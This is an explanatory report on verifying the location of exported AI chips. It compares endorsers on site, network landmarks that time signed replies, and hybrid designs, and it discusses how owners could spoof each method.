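# Location verification for AI chips: co-located, network-based and hybrid endorsers compared

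## What does it mean to prove where an AI chip is?

Location verification means checking, from outside, where an AI chip is after its maker has sold it. The chips are accelerators, specialised processors that companies install by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Interest in their location comes mostly from export controls. Since 2022, the US Department of Commerce has restricted sales of the most capable accelerators to some countries, including China.

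An export licence covers a sale to an approved buyer, but what happens to the chips afterwards is much harder to track, because neither the seller nor the regulator can directly observe where they run. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that once chips leave the exporter's control, their holder can resell them, transfer them or build them into a larger cluster. Many chips also pass through a server builder, a distributor and a small reseller before reaching the end customer, and Avellar and Grunewald think tracing the paperwork for every chip is infeasible.

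Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest public estimate of how many AI chips are diverted. Its median estimate is that 660,000 "H100-equivalents" had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), where one unit is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate draws on two methods. The first counts cases from indictments and press investigations and scales them up to account for undetected ones, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two results roughly agree, but the detection rate used in the first method is largely a guess (10% to 80%), and most of the underlying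 allegations have not yet reached a verdict.

One of those allegations concerns the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Sales records cannot show where the other 50,000 were. Trade documents do not help much either. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched them for restricted Nvidia chips shipped to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. That is a small fraction of Epoch AI's estimate, and C4ADS expects the true volume to be higher than what it found.

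Honest owners could also benefit from location verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that reliable location reports would give owners a cheap way to show that they still hold their chips, and might spare third countries from broader export bans. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification for exported AI chips.

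### Four claims about location

A regulator who asks where a chip is may want to establish any of four things: that the chip is near a given point, that it is inside a permitted country, that it is outside a forbidden country, or that it has not moved since the last check. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a similar list. The four claims are easy to confuse, but they differ a good deal in how much proof they need.

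Suppose a regulator has established that a chip is within 450 km of a server in Singapore. The chip can't be in mainland China, which is far outside that circle, but it could be in Kuala Lumpur or a large part of Sumatra instead of Singapore. Proving that a chip is inside a country requires the whole circle to fit within the border, which takes a very precise measurement if the country is small. A looser measurement is often enough to prove that a chip is outside a forbidden country, because the circle only has to avoid that country. IAPS therefore treats the anti-smuggling question as a separate and easier problem, which it thinks chip makers could tackle soon, whereas locating any chip anywhere still has unsolved difficulties.

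A claim about which country a chip is in also has a legal side that no measurement captures. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, the internet's technical standards body), treats the South Korean consulate in Los Angeles as being in Korea for most legal purposes, although the jurisdiction changes a few metres away. The draft therefore has separate fields for a country, an exclave and being "near to" another device whose position the reader already knows.

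A verifier can test the claim that a chip has not moved without knowing where the chip is. IAPS suggests recording how long a chip normally takes to answer a given server and looking for sudden changes. Such a change may mean that somebody has moved the chip, but it may also mean that the data centre has changed its network connection, so it is only a reason to investigate. Evidence that a chip has not moved is also no reassurance if the chip was in the wrong place at the first check.

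All four claims go out of date. Richardson expects a location result to remain valid for anything from seconds, for a satellite fix on a smartphone, to months, for a human audit of a data centre. The owner can move the chip while the result is still valid. How often to check is therefore part of the claim, since a regulator who accepts a six-month-old audit learns only where the chip was at the time of the audit.

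### What a chip can attest

Modern AI chips can already prove which chip they are. Each contains a device key, a secret number held in the hardware, which it uses to produce digital signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check. In attestation, a device uses such a signature to sign a statement about its identity and state.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the usual vocabulary for attestation. This IETF document, RFC 9334, is formally informational rather than a standard, and was written to give different systems common terms. The attester is the device that makes statements about itself, and those statements are its evidence. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device. The verifier weighs the evidence and the endorsements, and the relying party acts on the outcome.

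Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has bought an accelerator. In the factory, the manufacturer put a private device key into the chip and signed a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate is an endorsement, in which the manufacturer, as endorser, vouches that the private key exists only inside this genuine chip. Months later the verifier, perhaps a server that the manufacturer runs, sends the chip a nonce, which is an unpredictable random number. The chip, as attester, replies with evidence consisting of its identity, its firmware version and the nonce, all signed with the device key.

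The verifier now checks the signature against the certificate, and the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, which it has stored in advance as a "trust anchor". It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier reply, and compares the firmware with a list of approved versions. If everything matches, it signs an attestation result. The relying party, say an export-control office, reads the result and decides whether to open an inquiry.

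Now suppose somebody ships the chip to another country and plugs it in there. The chip signs the next nonce and every check passes as before, because nothing in the exchange depends on where the chip is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes this limitation in the attestation that cloud customers use to protect confidential workloads. Such an attestation report covers the processor model and the software running on it, but contains no evidence of the processor's physical location.

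A better chip would not close the gap, because location is not a property of the chip. Richardson compares it to the colour of a router's case or the cabinet the router stands in, facts that the router cannot sense and a third party has to supply. RFC 9334 already provides for such statements. An update to it, *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), says that endorsements may carry claims that the attester "is not in a position to self-assert".

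Location is still an awkward fit for an endorsement, because a chip can move. The endorsements that Thaler and colleagues mainly have in mind are static, such as the fact that a given key belongs to a given model of chip, and need no freshness check. They add that if an endorsement carries a fact that changes, the verifier must check how recent it is, as it does with evidence. A manufacturer can certify a device key once, in the factory, but someone has to keep renewing a statement about location.

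### Why satellite positions and IP addresses are weak evidence

GPS is accurate to within a few metres under good conditions, far better than network timing can achieve, but a satellite receiver fitted to a chip may get no signal inside a data centre. Richardson mentions equipment inside metal cages that satellite signals do not penetrate, and IAPS notes that GPS needs an unobstructed signal. An antenna on the roof would solve the reception problem, but the receiver would then report the antenna's position, not the chip's. The two would be connected by a cable in a building that the chip's owner controls.

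Forgery is the more serious weakness. Ordinary satellite signals are faint radio broadcasts, and someone nearby can drown them out or imitate them. IAPS estimates that equipment for faking a GPS position costs about $200, a tiny fraction of the price of an accelerator.

An IP address, the number that identifies a machine's internet connection, is weaker still. It is linked to a place by an administrative record, not a physical measurement. Traffic sent through an intermediary server, such as a VPN or proxy, appears to come from that server. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists IP-based location among the methods that VPNs and proxies easily defeat. IAPS has the same reservation about methods that use the names of nearby wifi networks.

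IAPS thinks these signals are probably good enough for an owner who is very worried about getting caught, such as an international company under close supervision, but inadequate for anyone with a real incentive to cheat. The problem in every case is that the verifier gets the information through the owner, whose claim it is trying to check.

### The distance bound

Timing is harder to fake in one important respect, because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known position, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and returns it, and the landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives.

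Let T be the round-trip time, t the shortest time in which the chip could possibly process the challenge, c the speed of light and d the distance between landmark and chip. The challenge takes at least d/c to arrive and the reply takes at least d/c to come back, so T cannot be less than 2d/c + t. Solving for d gives the distance bound:

d ≤ c(T − t)/2

Suppose the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign. That leaves at most 3 milliseconds of travel, or 1.5 each way. Light in a vacuum covers about 300,000 km per second, so the chip is at most 450 km away. Light is slower in optical fibre, about 200,000 km per second by Richardson's figure, which lowers the limit to 300 km.

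A cautious verifier uses 450 km, even though nearly all internet traffic travels through glass, because the landmark measures only the time and not what the signal passed through. Radio links carry signals at almost the vacuum speed, and an owner with enough at stake could use one for part of the route. A chip 400 km away might then reply within the 4 milliseconds, and a verifier that had assumed fibre would wrongly place it inside the 300 km circle. The 450 km figure holds whatever the owner does to the line, but it gives a circle with more than twice the area.

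The same reasoning applies to t. If the verifier allows 1 millisecond for signing but the chip can sign in half that time, the true limit is 525 km and the verifier's circle is too small. Setting t to zero is always safe, and in this example it raises the bound to 600 km. Each millisecond that the verifier cannot confidently assign to processing adds 150 km.

Congestion, a roundabout route or a deliberate pause lengthens T and so makes the circle larger, but the bound still holds. A distant chip therefore cannot use delay to pass as a near one, though a near chip can easily look distant. Timing can prove that a chip is close to a landmark but not that it is far from one, so the only way to show by timing that a chip is outside a forbidden country is to show that it is close to a landmark somewhere else. Because a slow reply is inconclusive, the verifier has to decide in advance how to treat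 an owner whose chips keep replying slowly.

The bound applies to whatever produced the reply, so the reply must be signed with the chip's device key. Without that signature, a fast reply shows only that some machine is nearby. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on checking rented accelerators, warns that network measurement alone is vulnerable to relays, which are devices in one place that pass challenges to a chip in another. If only the real chip can sign, a relay has to forward the nonce and wait for the signature, and the extra distance increases T. This protection lasts only while the key stays in the chip, because a thief who copied it could answer from anywhere.

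### Three designs

A co-located endorser is at the same site as the chips. It may be a visiting auditor who plugs a portable device into the machine, obtains a signed reply and records the building, aisle and cabinet, a procedure Richardson sketches. It may also be a device installed and left in the data centre to endorse the chips around it.

A network-based endorser is one or more landmarks elsewhere on the network that time the chip's signed replies. Each time gives a maximum distance, which places the chip within a circle around the landmark. Nobody has to enter the data centre, but the circles are usually hundreds of kilometres across, and the chip must be able to reach the landmarks over the network.

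A hybrid endorser combines the two. For example, remote landmarks might time a protected device inside the data centre, which then endorses the location of the chips beside it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for accelerators with built-in security hardware, allows a similar arrangement in which a landmark may itself be one of the protected devices, and the measurement can be very precise when that landmark is very near the chip. By the formula above, a net travel time of 10 nanoseconds means that two devices are within 1.5 metres of each other.

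These three names are not standardised. IAPS sorts methods by the signal they rely on, while Avellar and Grunewald list inspections, video checks and timing as separate tools that a regulator can layer. "Endorser" also has a wider sense here than in RFC 9334. An auditor who signs a statement about where a chip is located is an endorser in both senses. A landmark normally is not, because the IETF documents treat its timing measurement as evidence for the verifier to appraise. The wider sense is convenient because the auditor and the landmark both supply the one fact that the chip cannot.

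## How does an endorser inside the data centre vouch for a chip?

A co-located endorser can get within metres of a chip, which no remote server can, but being close does not establish which chip it is near. Accelerators of one model look alike, and a serial number printed on a case does not prove what is inside. The chip can prove its identity with its device key, but the proof reaches the endorser as data on a cable, and the chip may not be at the other end. The endorser therefore has to establish that the key that signed the reply is inside the hardware on the rack.

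An auditor can try to do this during a visit, and a device that stays on site can try to do it continuously.

### The visiting auditor

The fullest public procedure for a visit seems to be "proof of placement", an appendix to Richardson's draft of September 2026. He wrote the procedure with routers in mind, not AI chips. His slides for an IETF meeting, *Proof of Presence Endorsement* (Richardson, 2025), give the example of a router in a Toronto building. Every router of that model looks the same, so the auditor needs a way to find out which public key belongs to this one. Richardson imagines the auditor as a trained accountant from a large firm, or as a government regulator.

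Before the visit, the auditor receives a work order that identifies the device and usually includes the public half of its device key. She carries an audit device, such as a tablet, that has its own signing key. On site, she finds the machine and records its position. Richardson gives the example "Building 4, Aisle 37, Cabinet 9, Rack Unit 2-3", where a rack unit is a numbered slot in the cabinet, counted from the bottom. The auditor may also photograph the machine, scan its serial numbers and note which cable goes into which port.

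She then runs a cable from the tablet to the machine's console, the port technicians use to enter commands directly. The tablet waits for a login prompt, logs in to an account reserved for audits and sends a random 33-byte challenge. The machine replies with the same challenge and its unique identifier, manufacturer, model and software version, all signed with the device key. The tablet checks the signature against the public key in the work order.

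The exchange imitates a person typing. Richardson chose this because he thinks more sophisticated protocols over the same cable would be easier to spoof. He is also wary of using an Ethernet port instead. Network equipment is designed to pass traffic on to other machines, so an Ethernet connection could easily lead the auditor to a device elsewhere.

At its office, the endorsing agency checks the signature again, confirms that the reply matches the expected device, and reviews the auditor's record of the location before signing the endorsement. The tablet can instead sign the endorsement on the spot and load it into the machine. The machine can then present it to a verifier later, along with its own evidence.

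Accelerators would complicate this. They have no console port, so the cable would have to go to the server that houses them, and the server would pass a challenge to each accelerator. The owner controls the server's software, but that software cannot forge the accelerator's signature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's processors, reports that the processor replies with 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as its firmware or configuration, and signs them with an attestation key. It derives that key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. A firmware update therefore presumably changes the key, and a work order that listed only the old one would be out of date. The auditor would do better to check the certificate that identifies the chip itself.

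Richardson allows an endorsement from a human audit to remain valid for "months", but gives no exact figure. If the auditor has loaded the endorsement into the server and the owner ships the server abroad a week later, the endorsement goes with it and is still valid. A shorter validity period would help, but would require more visits.

### The sock-puppet problem

Richardson acknowledges that the main weakness of his procedure is what he calls the "sock-puppet" attack, in which the machine in front of the auditor could be a mock-up with a hidden connection to the real one elsewhere. The signature that reaches the tablet would be genuine, because the real device produced it, but the auditor would record the wrong location.

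The work order does not help here, because it ensures that the auditor knows which device she is meant to audit, and the sock puppet gives her a valid reply from that device. A direct cable is better than a network connection, but Richardson notes that somebody could redirect a console or USB cable too.

Richardson's partial remedies are meant to make the device do something the auditor can see. One command makes the lights beside a chosen port flash in a distinct pattern. Another takes a port out of service, so that the auditor can unplug the fibre and check that the expected connection goes down. He also suggests that the auditor could plug in cables in an unpredictable order and ask the device to report each one. These measures make a convincing mock-up harder to build, since it has to reproduce the real device's physical behaviour as well as relay its replies. They don't rule one out,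 because a mock-up can have its own lights and ports. Richardson thinks detecting such an attack requires physical examination.

The remedies have not advanced much. The first version of the procedure, *Proof of Position for Auditor managed Endorsements* (Richardson, 2025), left better signals as "the subject of further work", and the September 2026 version contains the same sentence. The existing signals also suit routers better than accelerators. A router has dozens of ports with lights beside them, while an accelerator sits inside a server, often under a heat sink or cooling plate. An auditor who opened the server could see what looked like an accelerator, but couldn't tell by looking whether it worked.

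Richardson's procedure does not time the reply, although doing so could help reveal a hidden connection to a distant chip, which would add delay. A console port is poorly suited to this. Many serial consoles run at 9,600 bits per second, so a single character takes about a millisecond to send, long enough for a signal to travel to a chip 150 km away and back. Useful timing needs a faster connection, and the proposals for endorsers that stay on site rely on one.

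### An endorser that stays

An installed device can repeat its check every few minutes, so a chip cannot leave the building for long without missing one. *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a "location anchor host", an ordinary server with a trusted location sensor attached, such as a satellite receiver or a mobile modem. The paper is the October 2025 version of the geofencing draft mentioned in the previous section. The design is meant for data residency, for example to prove to a bank or hospital that a cloud provider is processing its data in the right country.

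Krishnan and colleagues think that a sensor on every server would be too expensive and too hard to manage. In their design, only a few servers, called anchors, have sensors, and the other servers prove that they are close to an anchor. The anchor first gets its position from its sensor, and a mobile operator can use its network to confirm where the anchor's modem is. A separate service checks periodically, for example every five minutes, that the anchor still has the same receiver, modem, SIM card and trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that stores a server's keys. Another service checks that the other servers answer the anchor quickly enough to be in the same data centre.

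The draft assumes a cooperative owner. Krishnan and colleagues say it is feasible to check the anchor's components only where an enterprise owns and manages the hardware. The approach therefore suits a bank monitoring its own servers better than a regulator monitoring a suspected smuggler.

A continuous check also has to account for chips that don't answer. Avellar and Grunewald point out that chips cannot answer challenges during shipping or in a warehouse. Neither can a chip that is switched off for repair, so the endorser can report that a chip has stopped answering but not why.

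### Precision time signals

For the proximity check, Krishnan and colleagues turn to the Precision Time Protocol (PTP), which data centres use to keep their clocks in step. Two machines exchange messages and note the exact times at which they send and receive them. Suppose the anchor sends a message at time t₁ by its own clock. A server receives it at t₂ and sends a reply at t₃, both by the server's clock, and the reply reaches the anchor at t₄. The time that the messages spent travelling is

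(t₄ − t₁) − (t₃ − t₂)

Each bracket uses times from only one clock, so the two clocks need not be synchronised. Multiplying half the result by the signal speed gives a bound on the server's distance.

Ordinary PTP does not prove who sent a message. Where it has any protection, all the machines usually share one secret key, so any of them can impersonate any other. *Hardware-Rooted Attestation for Precision Time Protocol* (Krishnan, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each machine sign its messages with a key that cannot leave its security hardware. The signed token includes the timestamp in nanoseconds, a nonce from the verifier and a counter that only goes up, so that nobody can pass off an old message as a new one. Under the proposal, a verifier must not infer location from a single signed timestamp, and evidence of proximity has to combine round-trip times with readings from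 several observers.

Signing every message is slow. Krishnan and colleagues estimate that a typical TPM produces about five signatures per second, so an anchor would need more than three minutes to sign one message for each of 1,000 servers. The revised draft, *Hardware-Rooted Attestation for Precision Time Protocol* (Krishnan, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), therefore has the TPM vouch for a faster, short-lived key that signs messages in batches. Software or a network card hashes each message, combines the hashes into a tree, and signs only the root, so one signature covers the whole batch. The hardware records the timestamps separately, so a slow signature no longer affects the measurement.

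This solves the problem of signing time, but only if the verifier can trust the delay the server reports. If 50 microseconds pass between the anchor's message and the reply, and the server reports that it held the message for 49.9 of them, the remaining 0.1 microseconds put the server within 10 metres in optical fibre. A verifier that does not trust the server's figure has to use the full 50 microseconds, which raises the limit to 5 km. The signature shows which machine produced the timestamps, but they could still be false if the owner can interfere with the hardware or software that records them.

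In the design Krishnan and colleagues describe, either a program on the server or a programmable network card records and signs the times. They expect the card to be accurate to better than a microsecond, equivalent to about 100 metres of fibre, and the software to be less accurate. Neither option times the accelerator itself. The reply comes from the server or its network card, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the accelerator is in that server.

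All of this is a proposal, and there is no standard for signed PTP messages. The later geofencing drafts cover anchors that serve their neighbours in less detail. In the March 2026 version, Krishnan and colleagues assume by default that the anchor and the server doing the work are the same machine. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) leave the timing of neighbouring servers to future documents in the June 2026 version of *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*. They have published a reference implementation, but it demonstrates a server attesting its own software and location, not its distance from an anchor. If the demonstration has no sensor to read, it can take the location from a configuration file. That is reasonable for testing, but it is worthless as evidence against an owner who can edit the file.

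### What local timing can prove

Even an honest measurement may not show that a chip is in the building. Krishnan and colleagues assume that the longest round trip inside a data centre is between 500 and 1,000 microseconds, most of which is presumably delay in switches and software. A verifier that accepts any reply within that limit could accept a chip up to 50 to 100 km away by fibre. That may be enough to establish the country for a data centre in central France, but not for one in Singapore, because Johor Bahru in Malaysia is only about 20 km from the city centre.

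To do better, the verifier has to know how much of the round trip was processing. By the distance-bound formula, an uncertainty of 100 microseconds in the chip's signing time loosens the bound by 10 km in fibre, or 15 km if part of the route might be a radio link. To place a chip within 10 metres over fibre, the uncertainty can be no more than 100 nanoseconds. Even a fast processor typically takes tens of microseconds to compute a digital signature, so an exchange that includes signing in the timed portion is too slow to place a chip within a single room.

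Published attestation times are much longer still. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI, timed 100 attestations of a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H200 accelerator, from the start of the request to the verifier's answer. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a proposal for catching cheats in computer games, includes 50 timed runs of the TPM function built into an Intel processor. *ExclaveFL* (2024) timed signed reports from AMD's built-in security processor and from a virtual TPM, which imitates the component in software. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel use a different kind of reply. They run a test program whose results vary from one chip to the next because of tiny manufacturing differences, and they identify the chip by those results instead of by a key.

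| Operation | Source | Mean time | Distance bound if the verifier subtracts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 and processor attestation, including the verifier's check | *EnclaveX* | 1.16 s | 174,000 km |
| Signed statement from an Intel TPM | *TPM-Attest* | 2.10 s | 315,000 km |
| Signed report from AMD's security processor | *ExclaveFL* | under 7 ms | 1,050 km |
| Signed report from a virtual TPM | *ExclaveFL* | 4 ms | 600 km |
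| Fingerprint of an H200 | Tee and Happel | 2.9 s | 435,000 km |

The distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the distances in three of the five rows rule out no location. The H200 figure makes the chip look slower than it is, because the accelerator's own signature accounts for only part of the 1.16 seconds. There seems to be no public measurement of that part alone, and one from Nvidia or an independent laboratory would be useful.

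Subtracting the usual processing time is of limited help because processing time varies. The standard deviation in *EnclaveX* was 0.031 seconds, which corresponds to 4,700 km. Tee and Happel explain that an owner can move the chip and hide the extra travel time in this kind of variation. Even if the processing time were steady, the owner might find a way to speed the operation up, for example by running the chip faster than its rated speed. Saving 1% of 1.16 seconds would allow the chip to be about 1,700 km farther away without detection. The most that can safely be subtracted is the shortest possible processing time, which nobody knows for a complicated operation.

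### Replying at the speed of a circuit

Cryptographers solved a version of this problem in 1993, with protocols in which the timed reply needs almost no computation. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, took the signature out of the timed exchange altogether. Applied to an AI chip, their scheme has three stages:

1. The chip picks a string of secret random bits and commits to them, which means that it sends a value that fixes the bits without revealing them.
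2. The endorser sends one random bit at a time. The chip immediately returns that bit, flipped if the next secret bit is 1 and unchanged if it is 0. The endorser times each exchange.
3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole conversation with its device key. This can take as long as it likes, because the clock has stopped.

A relay near the endorser does not have the secret bits, so it can either guess each answer or forward the question to the real chip and reply late. Each guess has a one in two chance of being right, so the chance of guessing correctly in all of 20 rounds is about one in a million, and each further round halves it. The scheme assumes that the secret bits stay inside the chip until the end. If the owner could extract them in time, a nearby relay could answer for the chip.

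The endorser also doesn't have to trust the chip's reported processing time, unlike with PTP. If the circuit is fast, the endorser can get a tight bound on the distance without subtracting any processing time. A circuit that answers within a nanosecond adds at most 15 cm to the bound.

A fast circuit also needs a suitable connection. Hancke and Kuhn note in *An RFID distance bounding protocol* that bounds of metres or decimetres require special arrangements at the physical layer, meaning the wires or radio link itself. Their protocol, designed for the small radio tags in access cards and shop goods, tolerates some wrong bits because a rapid exchange of single bits leaves no room for the usual error correction. An ordinary data-centre network is unsuitable for such an exchange because it groups bits into packets and passes them through switches. Richardson writes in his geographic draft that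 a round trip of 1 nanosecond in fibre puts two devices within a metre of each other. The formula actually gives a limit of 10 cm, but few networked devices could respond that quickly.

Room-level proof for an accelerator would need a dedicated link to the endorser and a small reply circuit that works without firmware. The circuit would have to be inside the chip or inseparable from it, because timing a circuit elsewhere on the server would limit where the server could be, but not where the chip could be. None of the IETF drafts includes such a circuit. The circuit would also take longer to introduce than remote timing, for which Avellar and Grunewald think a firmware update could be enough.

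The alternative is to control the link physically. If the endorser is connected to the server by a short cable that an inspector can follow from end to end, the exact time of the reply matters much less, because the signal can't be diverted along the way. This is a permanent version of Richardson's audit cable. As with that cable, a sock puppet at the far end might be passing the challenge on, so the inspector would have to examine and perhaps seal the server as well as the cable.

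### When the endorser moves

All of these methods establish that a chip is near the endorser, but they establish which country it is in only if the endorser is where the verifier thinks it is. Richardson's "near to" field is likewise only as reliable as the other location claim it points to.

An installed endorser is often an ordinary server, and an owner who can move a rack of accelerators can usually move the endorser too. In their June 2026 draft, Krishnan and colleagues call this "anchor displacement" and list it beside relays as a threat to proximity checks, but leave the remedies for both to later documents. More precise timing does not help, because if the owner ships the endorser and 500 servers to another country and reconnects them in the same racks, every local round trip takes the same time as before and every signature is still valid.

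The anchor's location sensor is supposed to catch this, but it brings back the weaknesses of satellite signals. The TPM signs whatever the sensor reports, and Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that this includes false data. They recommend using signals with cryptographic authentication, which Europe's Galileo satellites provide, and checking the location against the mobile network. Authentication makes a signal hard to forge, but it does not by itself prevent someone from receiving a genuine signal in the right place and relaying it. The mobile operator is a more independent source, but the draft warns that somebody may compromise or coerce it, which is a real concern if the operator is in the country that wants the chips.

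Having the chips vouch for one another has the same problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two ways to check that a large group of chips is still together in one data centre. The chips could verify each other's identities directly, or a verifier could set them a computation that only a large number of them in one place could finish in time. Both would be useful against an owner who sells off chips a few at a time, because the group would shrink, but an owner who moved the whole group would still pass. To detect that, the verifier needs a reference point that the owner cannot move along with the chips.

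## How do distant servers establish a chip's location?

Landmarks are reference points of this kind, because they stay in place when the owner ships the chips abroad. The 2024 IAPS report by Brass and Aarne seems to be the first detailed proposal to use landmarks for AI chips. They took the method from research on cloud storage, where customers wanted to check that providers kept their data in the country named in the contract. A storage company that moves files abroad to save money is a fairly mild adversary, and IAPS warns that most published schemes assume no stronger one.

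### One check, step by step

A later IAPS outline, informed by interviews with seven academics, turns the proposal into a procedure. Before any chip takes part, the landmarks measure the delays between one another to calibrate the system. The operator knows where each landmark is, so every pair links a measured delay to a known distance. The operator can use many pairs to draw a curve showing the greatest distance to expect for any delay. In the version IAPS favours, about 95% of the observed pairs lie below the curve. Routes and congestion change, so the operator has to repeat the calibration regularly.

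Next, the chip's owner has to let the messages through, because a data centre's firewall normally blocks them. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark and proves its identity. That landmark then passes the chip's network address to other landmarks within range of the declared site.

Each landmark then sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it with its device key and returns it, and the landmark records the round-trip time. The landmark does this perhaps 20 times and keeps only the fastest time, which is the best guide to distance because queues and detours can only add delay. It converts that time into a maximum distance, which gives a disc on the map centred on the landmark. The chip must be in the area where all the discs overlap. If the declared site is outside that area, either the declaration or one of the measurements is wrong. IAPS would repeat the whole check over hours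 or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

Suppose a cloud company declares that a chip is in Prague, and landmarks in Vienna, Berlin and Frankfurt measure how long it takes to respond. The times in the table are invented but plausible for European networks, and they include the time the chip takes to sign. The verifier does not subtract the signing time and assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the radius. The last four columns give the true distance from each landmark to four cities.

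| Landmark | Fastest reply | Radius of disc | Prague (declared) | Paris | Rome | Kaliningrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 6 ms | 900 km | 250 km | 1,030 km | 760 km | 780 km |
| Berlin | 7 ms | 1,050 km | 280 km | 880 km | 1,180 km | 520 km |
| Frankfurt | 8 ms | 1,200 km | 410 km | 480 km | 960 km | 950 km |

Prague is inside all three discs, so the declaration passes. The overlap is smaller than any one disc. Paris is outside the Vienna disc but inside the other two, and Rome is outside the Berlin disc. Moscow is outside all three, but Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, is inside all three, so the verifier can't conclude that the chip is outside Russia.

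If the verifier assumes that the signals went through optical fibre, at 100 km per millisecond of round trip, the discs shrink to 600, 700 and 800 km, and Kaliningrad is too far from both Vienna and Frankfurt. To cheat, the owner would need a link from Kaliningrad that was much faster than fibre for most of the way. IAPS doubts that this is practical, because switching the signal from fibre to radio or laser and back takes time, and it uses the fibre speed in its own examples. The verifier can rule out Russia in this case if it accepts that argument; otherwise it needs a closer landmark.

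### Why cables make the discs so large

Both sets of discs are much larger than they need to be for an honest chip, mainly because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS followed a packet from Moscow to a server in New York through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The packet covered 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. A round trip on that route takes at least 110 milliseconds in fibre. Under the vacuum formula, that time gives a limit of about 16,600 km, more than twice the true distance.

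Delay can be nearly unrelated to distance. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, and about 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. A reply that takes this long to reach Seoul could have come from anywhere on Earth.

Researchers trying to locate ordinary internet servers ran into this problem two decades ago. The calibration step comes from one of their solutions, constraint-based geolocation (2004), in which the landmarks measure delays between each other. Calibration can help a good deal where networks are dense and regular. The IAPS outline cites studies that located machines to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and about as precisely in the United States using 450.

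In the Prague example, calibration might show that machines 6 milliseconds from Vienna are nearly always within 450 km of it. That radius comfortably excludes Kaliningrad but includes Munich and Budapest, so it does not prove that the chip is in the Czech Republic.

A calibrated disc is a statistical estimate, however, and a signal can travel faster than the calibration assumes without breaking any law of physics. If 95% of the pairs lie below the curve, about one honest measurement in 20 produces a disc that leaves out the machine's true position. With ten landmarks and independent errors, there is a 40% chance that at least one disc is wrong. Repeating the check helps if the cause is a temporary network condition, but not if the chip has an unusually direct line to a landmark, because it will seem too close to that landmark every time.

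An owner can also get such a line on purpose. IAPS worries mainly about "dark fibre", spare strands in existing cables that anyone can lease and that avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. Most of the academic literature assumes, often implicitly, that nobody will do this. Calibration therefore shrinks the discs only by assuming that the owner's connection is about as slow as everyone else's, which is reasonable for an ordinary company but less so for a state.

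### What a slow reply means

The 2024 IAPS report uses an example involving Japan and China to show that fast and slow replies should be treated differently. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first case, the company installs the chip in Tokyo. Real ping times between data centres in the two cities average 4.665 milliseconds one way. Light in fibre travels 933 km in that time, so the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka. IAPS concludes that the chip is very unlikely to be in China.

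In the second case, the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The ping now takes 24.24 milliseconds, and the radius grows to 4,848 km, more than three times the real distance. The verifier can't rule out China, but Tokyo is also inside the disc, so the reply is consistent with the company's declaration. IAPS would treat this result as a reason to investigate.

A fast reply from the chip shows that it is near the server, but a single slow reply may be due to distance, congestion or deliberate delay. IAPS therefore suggests setting a fixed time limit and treating any slower reply as a failure to rule out the forbidden country. The owner then has to arrange a connection good enough to pass.

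Honest owners will sometimes fail the check. The Tokyo result only narrowly rules out China, because the nearest Chinese territory, in Jilin province, is about 960 km from Osaka. IAPS used plain pings between data centres, and adding half a millisecond for signing would push the edge of the disc into Jilin. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would increase the radius to 1,400 km, enough to include Shanghai. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expects that using the vacuum speed would often leave honest chips uncleared, perhaps in more than half of cases. In this example, a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem because the reply would arrive several milliseconds sooner.

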